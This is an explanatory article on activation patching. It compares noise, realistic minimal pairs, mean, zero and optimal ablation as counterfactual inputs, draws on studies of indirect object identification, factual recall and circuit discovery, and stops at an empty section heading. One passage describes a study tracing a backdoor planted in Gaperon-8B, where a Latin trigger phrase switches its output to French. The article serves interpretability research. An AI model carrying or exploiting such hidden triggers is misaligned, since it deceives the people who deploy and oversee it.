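# How the choice of counterfactual inputs shapes the conclusions of activation patching

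## What activation patching does and where the counterfactual input enters

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces some of its intermediate values (activations) with other values, and measures how the output changes. If replacing one component's output makes a correct answer wrong, or restores the correct answer after it was lost, the component probably plays some part in producing that answer. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Its other names in that field include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

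The replacement values usually come from a second run of the same network on a different text, the counterfactual input, which papers also call the corrupted, source or donor input. The researcher chooses this text, and the choice affects what the experiment can show. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark. If the activations come from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the experiment shows where the model represents the language of the prompt, and it may not affect the mechanism that recalls the fact.

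### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector called an embedding, which starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads copy information to each position from earlier tokens, attending to some more strongly than others. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. The model then converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A patching experiment can overwrite activations at any of these points, from the whole residual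 stream at one position down to a single neuron.

### Three runs and one number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", an input on which it shows the behavior, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
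3. In the patched run it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the patched run outputs "Paris" where the corrupted run did not, the component carries information that affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every head or layer of interest and plots the results.

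To put a number on the change, many studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale the change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has moved the logit difference 3 of the 6 units between the corrupted and clean runs, so its effect is 0.5. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean logit difference, and 0 means it made no difference. Some components push against the correct answer, and restoring one of them gives a negative effect.

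The counterfactual enters the calculation at several points. It sets the corrupted score, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It usually determines the wrong answer too, since "Rome" is used only because the prompt mentions the Colosseum. And in the patched run, the rest of the model still works from the Colosseum prompt. If the researcher had chosen a prompt that gave "Paris" and "Rome" equal logits, a patched run with a logit difference of 0 would score 0 instead of 0.5.

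### Noising and denoising

The three-run procedure above puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising puts counterfactual activations into a clean run and tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behavior. The two methods can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit.

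In their toy circuit, components A and B both feed into C, and only C reaches the output. Suppose first that C works like an AND gate and needs the right signal from both A and B. Noising any of the three components breaks the behavior, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising A or B alone doesn't restore the behavior, because the other is still corrupted, but denoising C does. Now suppose that C works like an OR gate and needs the right signal from only one of them. Denoising either A or B restores the behavior, while noising just one does no damage because the other still supplies the signal. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate.

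Denoising can also hide the role of earlier components. A late component's activation depends on their outputs, so restoring its clean value also restores whatever they contributed through it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one later neuron that turns the combination into the answer. With random English words as the counterfactual, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize". Noising shows that the head and both word embeddings are also necessary.

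Necessity and sufficiency in this sense hold only for the pair of prompts in use. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It misses any component that encodes only that the answer should be a country, because its activation is much the same in both runs and swapping it has little effect.

### The running example: indirect object identification

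Much of the evidence about counterfactual inputs comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

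A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that they believe implements this procedure. (A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a behavior.) They sorted the heads into seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and signal that the name has appeared before. Induction Heads produce the same signal using Previous Token Heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces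 the model's confidence. Backup Name Mover Heads take over when the regular ones fail. Wang and colleagues discovered these backups when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This is an example, in a real model, of the OR gate from the previous section.

Two counterfactuals are common for this task. One, which Zhang and Nanda use, changes which name is repeated, so that the second clause reads "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The result is still a valid IOI sentence with the two roles exchanged, so a clean logit difference of 3 becomes roughly −3, as in the worked case above. Because both prompts contain a repeated name, patching would not reveal a component that responds only to the presence of a repetition, regardless of which name is repeated.

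The other common choice is to fill the template with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, and there is no single right answer. Wang and colleagues chose such sentences because replacement values from ordinary IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name is a duplicate, which helps with the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names when the aim is to find and confirm every relevant component.

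A third, intermediate version, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), changes only the second "John" to a new name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. The corrupted logit difference is near 0, so the denominator of the patching formula is roughly half what it is when the names are swapped.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, runs IOI on GPT-2 small, the model first used for the task, and on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. It uses a fixed set of counterfactuals for each sentence so that competing methods are tested on the same comparisons.

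### Where the replacement values come from

Swapping internal values between two inputs came to language model research from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In its textbook example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug therefore affects health both directly and through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediates, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The difference between these ratios is the total effect of changing the word. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed the word but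 held one component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", which is activation patching as researchers now practice it. On one dataset, patching ten heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses noise in place of the second sentence that Vig and colleagues needed for each prompt. Its method, causal tracing, first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". It then repeats the run with random Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With the noise, the model usually no longer gives the answer, "Seattle". The method then restores one hidden state at a time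 to its clean value and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Noise is still in use, partly because it is convenient: nobody has to write a counterfactual. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and scores restoration with the same normalized formula, applied to probabilities. The convenience may have a drawback, since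 Zhang and Nanda found that patching with noise and patching with realistic pairs can point to different components.

Other studies take replacement values from random inputs, or use averages or constants. For one attention head, with the clean sentence about Mary and John as input, the main options are as follows.

| Replacement | What takes the place of the head's output |
|---|---|
| Noise | Its output after the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of the second "John" |
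| Minimal pair | Its output on the same sentence with Mary doing the giving |
| Resampled | Its output on another IOI sentence picked at random |
| Mean | Its average output over many sentences with three unrelated names |
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Optimal | One fixed vector, tuned so that the model's predictions suffer as little as possible across the task |

Strictly speaking, a minimal pair is a special case of resampling where the other input differs from the clean one only in the detail under study. Causal tracing adds noise to the corrupted run and then restores the clean value, so the table shows noise used in the opposite, less common direction.

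Zero ablation may be the least neutral of these, though it looks the most neutral. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and that later components may rely on the activation's usual average as a constant offset. They also found the results noisy in practice, and used means instead. Replacing an activation with its mean removes whatever varies across the averaged sentences and keeps whatever stays constant, so the researcher still has to choose which sentences to average. They averaged over three-name sentences, separately for each template, because the same position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another.

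Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the newest method, optimal ablation, as replacing an activation with the constant *a*\* that minimizes the expected loss between the patched model's predictions and the full model's predictions on the task. The constant has no closed-form solution, so they start from the mean and use gradient descent. They also distinguish total ablation, where the replacement contains no information about the sentence the model is reading, from partial ablation, where it still depends on that sentence. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values give total ablation, while noise and minimal pairs give partial ablation.

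### How automated methods use the same pair

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand, one group of heads at a time. Automated methods instead target the connections between components, called edges. The residual stream is a sum, so each component's input is the total of what earlier components have written to the stream. A researcher can therefore change one component's contribution to a single later component without changing it for the others. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

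*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced the algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It takes a set of clean prompts, a matching set of counterfactual prompts and a threshold. Starting at the output and working back toward the input, ACDC removes one edge at a time by overwriting the edge's activation with its activation on the counterfactual prompt. After each removal, it measures how much the model's predictions differ from the full model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the removal increases the divergence by less than the threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

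In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges for this task, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues also report that all the methods they compared were "very sensitive to the corrupted distribution". On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones and recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

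Testing edges one by one is slow, since each test takes another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching or EAP, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together. It scores an edge by

$$(z' - z)^\top \nabla L$$

where *z* is what the edge carries on the clean prompt, *z′* is what it carries on the counterfactual prompt, and ∇*L* is the gradient, which tells how quickly the loss responds to a small change at that point. The edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign, make up the circuit. Take an edge that carries a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the counterfactual, with a gradient of 0.4. Its score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If another counterfactual happens to leave the edge at 2, its score is 0, however steep the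 gradient.

EAP only roughly approximates activation patching. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with those from actual patching on a task of completing Python documentation and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). But averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had already found by hand.

EAP measures the gradient only at the clean prompt, so an important edge gets a score near zero if the loss happens to be flat there. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for judging which input words matter. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, measures the gradient at each blend and multiplies the average gradient by the same difference *z′* − *z*. Five blends were enough in their experiments. The counterfactual now enters the score twice, in the difference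 and in the blends where the gradient is measured.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) still calls EAP-IG the state of the art. The paper's own refinement, CEAP, keeps the same two endpoints but weights the gradient at each step by how far the edge's activation moved during that step. With all of these methods, the researcher has to choose the counterfactual. The usual faithfulness test of the finished circuit then fills every edge outside the circuit with activations from the same counterfactual prompts.

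### Seven studies, seven procedures

Choosing the counterfactual is one of several decisions in a patching procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six: how finely to divide the model, what type of connection to patch, which value to put in, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to patch the circuit itself or everything outside it. The paper compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two used the same procedure. The seven are Vig and colleagues on gender bias, Meng and colleagues on factual recall, Wang and colleagues on IOI, ACDC, Heimersheim and Janiak on a circuit for Python docstrings, the original Greater-Than study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, and Nanda and colleagues on facts about sports players.

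| Study | Parts | Patched unit | Value put in | Positions | Direction | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean | All | Denoising | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean | Specific | Denoising | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Path to find the circuit, node to test it | Mean | Specific | Noising | Outside circuit |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Counterfactual | All | Noising | Outside circuit |
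| Docstring | Heads | Node | Clean | Specific to find the circuit, all to test it | Denoising | Circuit |
| Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Counterfactual | All | Noising | Outside circuit |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Path | Counterfactual | Specific | Noising | Outside circuit |

Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it. Patching an edge changes what only one later component receives, and patching a path confines the change to one chosen route through the model. For the gender-bias study, Miller and colleagues treat the sentence with "man" as the clean one, although either sentence could be called clean.

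Some of the differences are slight. The Greater-Than and sports-player studies differ only in token positions, and ACDC differs from the Greater-Than study only in patching edges instead of paths. If anything, the survey understates the variety, because its column for values does not record what the counterfactual was. The gender-bias and factual-recall studies are both listed as "clean", but Vig and colleagues patched activations into a run on a different sentence, while Meng and colleagues patched them into a run on noise. The entry "counterfactual" is just as broad. For Greater-Than it means a prompt whose start year ends in "01", while ACDC uses a separate set of prompts for each task.

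## The case for realistic minimal pairs over random noise

Many researchers hold that a counterfactual input should be text the model could encounter in practice. Zhang and Nanda give the longest argument for this view. They prefer symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words of a prompt for related words with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt is as ordinary as the clean one, so every activation the researcher copies or overwrites is one the model produces on normal text.

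Adding random noise does not guarantee that the input stays on-distribution. Causal tracing usually adds noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. If the embeddings scatter around zero, a noised embedding is about √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as long as an ordinary one, and its cosine similarity to the original is only about 0.3. The model was not trained on inputs like this. Causal tracing restores a real activation from the clean run, but the rest of the patched run is still computed from the noised embeddings. If restoring a component has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or later layers may be malfunctioning because of the noise.

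Heimersheim and Nanda also argue that realistic swaps give more control over what changes. Noise on "The Eiffel Tower" hides both which landmark the prompt is about and the fact that the subject is a landmark, whereas swapping in the Colosseum changes only which landmark it is.

### Causal tracing and factual recall

In the best-known result of causal tracing, Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers in GPT-2 XL recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. Restoring clean states had large effects in the middle layers at that token and, as expected, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten adjacent layers at a time because restoring single outputs had negligible effects. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of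 the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the form of the noise. Uniform noise, and noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, produced smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Extending the noise to the token after the subject left the pattern much the same. Much weaker noise, however, damaged the model's predictions so little that there was almost nothing to restore. None of these checks replaced the noise with a second real sentence.

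Zhang and Nanda made that comparison. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers from the datasets used in the original work. One pair was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). They used each prompt once as the clean input and once as the counterfactual. They restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time.

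With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as in the original study. With real words, the peak hardly stood out. The noise peak was 2 to 5 times higher, depending on how many layers were restored together. The contrast appeared with both probability and logit difference, and again in GPT-2 large.

Restoring several layers at once also sharpened the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, the peak was weak or absent with either corruption. In the original setting, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The extra height may be real, because the layers jointly do something that none can do alone, or it may arise simply because restoring them together keeps corrupted information out of those layers.

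The noise result may still be right, even though the peak is lower with real words. Don Shula and Honus Wagner are both sportsmen, so swapping one for the other leaves that part of the subject's identity unchanged. If the middle layers also help establish that the subject is a sportsman, patching would show this with noise but not with the pair.

### Different heads for the same task

Zhang and Nanda studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using 500 prompts. They corrupted only the second "John" in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored each attention head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table shows where the two corruptions disagreed. Head 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting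 both from 0.

| Metric | Detected only with real words | Detected only with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | None | 3.0 |
| Probability | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

The two corruptions give different lists of heads under every metric. Under logit difference, the metric Zhang and Nanda recommend, the lists differ only by head 3.0, which was detected only with noise. This counts in favor of noise, because 3.0 is a Duplicate Token Head in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found. Every other head detected in this experiment also belongs to that circuit. Across the three metrics, Zhang and Nanda detected only seven of the circuit's 26 heads with real words and nine with noise.

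The metric explains one entry in the table, for Negative Name Mover Head 11.10, which works against the right answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" cut the average probability of the right answer to 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and it did not. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so restoring the head could lower it further.

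The contrast was sharper on the Greater-Than task. Replacing "45" with "01" in "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" detected five heads under logit difference, four of which earlier studies had also found. Noise detected eight, including only two of those four, and its plots showed little concentration. The comparison favors real words, though, because the earlier studies had found their heads with the same "01" replacement.

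Zhang and Nanda also tested Python documentation completion on a four-layer model without MLPs. When they measured effects by logit difference, noise again detected many extra heads. With both noise and minimal pairs, the two heads that earlier work had identified as moving the answer into place still had the largest effects.

### Evidence that noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the heads themselves, and they found a sign of this in head 0.10 of the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, this head works as a Duplicate Token Head and helps the model. Under noise, restoring it appeared to hurt the model. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

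They also measured the Name Mover Heads' attention, which averaged 0.58 on "Mary" for clean prompts. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the pattern stayed the same with the two names exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The split alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because a working mechanism could also produce it when the input doesn't show which name occurred twice. Replacing the second "John" with an ordinary word like "Sally" could have this effect, since no name is then repeated and nothing in the sentence favors "Mary" over "John".

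A restoration test gives stronger evidence. The S-Inhibition Heads pass information to the Name Movers about which name to avoid. If noise only removed that information, restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs should bring the behavior back. When the prompt was corrupted with real words, this patch restored the behavior, with a normalized logit difference of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. When the prompt was corrupted with noise, the same patch reached only 0.49, and the Name Movers did not regain their normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also reaches the Name Movers by other routes, which restoring the S-Inhibition Heads cannot correct.

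They call this evidence tentative. The two corrupted runs differ in more than how natural their inputs are, because changing "John" to "Mary" gives the model a clear signal to avoid the wrong name, while noise gives it no clear signal. Testing "Sally" would separate the two explanations, because that sentence has no repeated name, like the noised input, but consists of ordinary words.

### Minimal pairs also disagree with each other

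Even when using real words, the experimenter must choose which ones to change. Zhang and Nanda repeated the IOI experiment but kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

This time they detected all three Name Movers in five of the six combinations of corruption and metric. The exception, real-word corruption measured by probability, revealed only one. When they had corrupted the second "John", all six combinations missed at least two of the three. However, the new version revealed only Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, and none of the S-Inhibition Heads that had stood out before.

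The circuit's structure suggests why restoring an S-Inhibition Head has a larger effect than restoring a Name Mover. When the second "John" becomes "Mary", both original names are still in the sentence, and only the repeated name changes. Restoring one S-Inhibition Head can redirect several Name Movers toward "Mary" at once, while restoring one Name Mover brings back only that head's own contribution.

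When "Alice" and "Bob" replace the first two names, "Mary" no longer appears in the sentence. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head may still direct the Name Movers' attention to the first name, but they will copy "Alice", which doesn't make the model more likely to predict "Mary". To recover that prediction, the restored output has to contain the name "Mary" itself, and the Name Movers are the heads that write it.

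On this task, which word was corrupted mattered more than whether it was corrupted with noise or replaced with a real word. With the first two names corrupted and logit difference as the metric, both methods detected the same five heads. Changing which name was corrupted removed two of the Name Movers from the detected heads and added the S-Inhibition Heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of word to corrupt, since each traces different information.

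Heimersheim and Nanda set out what different changes to an IOI sentence can trace. Applied to the sentence above, with only the names shown, their scheme looks like this:

| Names in the counterfactual | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
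| Alice and Bob … Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |

In the second row, the answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but is still the first name in the sentence. A head that encodes only "the answer is the first name" has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect. In the first row, the answer moves from the first name to the second, so patching that head would have an effect.

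*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one number to find out what a component contributes to number comparison. For example, the clean prompt might ask for the larger of 80 and 50, and the counterfactual replaces 80 with 20, so the answer becomes 50. If patching a clean state into the counterfactual run made the model answer 80, the state would carry the number itself. Instead the model answers 20, which shows that the patch transfers the information that the number in that position is the larger one, and the model then outputs whatever number is there. If noise replaced the 80, there would be no definite number to output, and the two possibilities would be much harder to tell apart.

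### What noise still offers

Noise is practical because it needs no partner prompt. The two prompts in a minimal pair normally need the same number of tokens, because patching copies activations position by position. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters handle damaged text. They damaged prompts in four ways but could use only two for patching: word replacements and misspellings. Deleting words and inserting irrelevant sentences misalign the token positions. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when no aligned or comparable words exist.

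Noise saves less work than it seems to if the metric is logit difference, because a noised prompt doesn't provide a wrong answer to compare with the right one. Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from the paired prompt even when they used noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* also scores its noised runs by comparing the true answer with a chosen false one.

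Noise also needs tuning. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that a model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original work. Similarly, the models that Garg and Beck tested on damaged text often answered correctly despite the damage. A well-chosen pair avoids this problem because its second prompt has a different right answer, and the researcher can check that the model gives that answer.

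Noise does not always produce the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. They corrupted the two numbers in the final problem and restored one MLP layer at a time. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with other numbers gave a peak up to 4 times as concentrated as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. Because the bias from noise varies between tasks, researchers can't correct for it with a constant adjustment.

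Zhang and Nanda say only that noise could conceivably lead to illusory results, and they recommend real words wherever possible. Some later work cites them for a stronger claim. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) states that recent studies have shown noise to produce illusory results, and gives Zhang and Nanda as the source.

Realistic minimal pairs reduce the off-distribution problem but don't remove it. Each activation in the patched run comes from normal text, but the combination may be one that no text would produce. For example, a late layer may receive a signal for Paris from one component and a signal for Rome from all the others. This concern applies to any patching between two inputs.

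### Comparisons on newer models

The largest model Zhang and Nanda tested, GPT-J, dates from 2021, and most of their experiments used versions of GPT-2. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart on a language model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a backdoor during training so that a nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. They corrupted the phrase with noise in their main experiments, then repeated the central measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the phrase with the embeddings of random common words such as "the" and "of".

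The choice between noise and common words made little difference in the later layers. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the clean state at the last token in layer 7, 15 or 31, or restored the final MLP, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the state recovered 1% of the French signal with noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that heads in the next few layers are still gathering the phrase from its separate tokens. Noise corrupts the input to those heads, so they cannot finish gathering the phrase even after the patch. Zhang and Nanda suspected the same kind of failure in the Name Movers of GPT-2 small, and the model here is more than 60 times that size.

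Kulumba and colleagues also read some of the model's output under noise, and in 6 of 10 cases it was degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code. They nevertheless conclude that all their claims about the circuit's structure hold under both corruptions. Their results support this for the final MLP. There is weaker support for the claim that the signal builds up mainly around layers 4 and 5, since with common words nearly half of it was already recoverable at layer 3.

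Nine random common words are not a minimal pair, because nobody would write them in a row. The comparison shows the benefit of using real embeddings but leaves open whether a natural sentence would do better. The same nine Latin tokens in scrambled order would have been a closer match, since they usually fail to trigger French, but Kulumba and colleagues used them only as a control.

Golovanevsky and colleagues tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which take both images and text, with pairs of photographs that differ in one labeled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Patching with these pairs showed that early and middle MLP layers matter, whereas with noise only the last layer stood out. Pairs made by editing one element of a photograph with an image generator gave similar patterns to the real pairs.

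That agreement between two kinds of realistic pair is good evidence. They also trust the image pairs because patching with them highlights middle MLP layers, as causal tracing did in GPT-2 XL. This argument is weaker, because the causal tracing result came from noise, and in Zhang and Nanda's experiments the peak at those layers faded when real words replaced the noise.

Newer studies of such models mostly compare one artificial corruption with another. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with random pixels, plain black or plain white, then restored the clean activations at the text tokens in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about where objects are and how they relate, the model answered correctly in 95% to 97% of cases with all three corruptions. On object recognition, it answered correctly in 82% of cases with random pixels and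 92% with black or white. Restoring every layer at once recovers nearly all of the clean behavior, so the choice of corruption can have little effect, and none of the three is a realistic image.

*Where To Look?* (2026) measured the correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment in several models, using either blur or the kind of noise that image generators use as the corruption. The correlation was low for most models under both, but for LLaVA-NeXT it was 0.04 with noise and −0.02 with blur. The choice of corruption didn't change the general conclusion, but it would have changed the sign of the correlation reported in a study of LLaVA-NeXT alone.

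In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the image inputs of 25 models, both by adding noise and by swapping images. Because the typical size of the image embeddings varied more than tenfold between models, they tuned the noise for each model until noised and clean embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. They wanted to find models in which corrupting the image disturbs the early layers. Deleting image tokens caused the same early disturbance as noise. Shuffling the tokens caused almost none, although it changed the input more than any other corruption they tried. The early disturbance therefore depended on what information the corruption removed, not simply on how far it moved the input.

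Noise remains common in this area. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to every image token to reduce accuracy to chance in four families of current models.

Replacement activations taken from real data can also give unstable results. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) looked for image computations that Qwen2.5-VL-3B could do without by replacing the outputs of its attention and MLP layers at image tokens. Zeros and noise did more immediate damage than averages. Activations from a randomly chosen real image token were competitive in some layers, probably because their scale was realistic, but the results varied with the token drawn. A random real activation carries its own content, so advocates of minimal pairs want the counterfactual to match the clean input in everything except the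 detail under study.

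## The case for averages, learned constants and methods without paired inputs

Patching with a minimal pair can't show that a component matters if its activation is the same in both runs. Someone also has to devise the pair. For these reasons, some researchers replace activations with averages or learned constants, or look for circuits without a second input.

### What a pair cannot show

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task.

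In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The correct text after a later `current` is `.add` if the code created that variable with `set()`, and `+=` if the code created it as a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in how the code creates the variable. The model solves the task with two attention heads. The first copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`. When the name appears again at the end of the prompt, the second head uses this copy to find that position and copies the variable's type to the end of the prompt.

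The model needs both steps. But the two prompts in a pair share a variable name, which changes only between pairs, so the part of the circuit that copies the name behaves alike on both. Replacing its activation with the counterfactual one changes nothing, and a researcher could leave that part out of the circuit without lowering its score. Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments it was much easier to get good scores with activation patching, but the circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying". They give no figures for this, so the case against patching with these pairs rests on the reasoning above, which seems sound.

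Different pairs would reveal the missing step. Suppose the counterfactual prompt calls the variable `total` throughout. If a researcher patched the first head's activation from that prompt into the original run, the second head would have to match `current` against `total`. Varying more details between the prompts therefore hides fewer steps, but the researcher has to suspect that the name matters before deciding to vary it.

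Li and Janson similarly object that a counterfactual prompt usually shares all but a few tokens with the clean one, so the replacement activation still depends on the clean input and may carry information that helps with the task. They also list tasks for which paired prompts are hard to write. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position. Swapping the order of two directions, such as turning left and walking a block, changes the tokens at many positions, and a misspelled word may split into several tokens. In their view, interpretability researchers will eventually have to test broad claims, such as that certain components play no part in keeping text grammatical. Testing such a claim would take a wide range of ordinary text that has no paired prompts.

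### Averages and the dataset behind them

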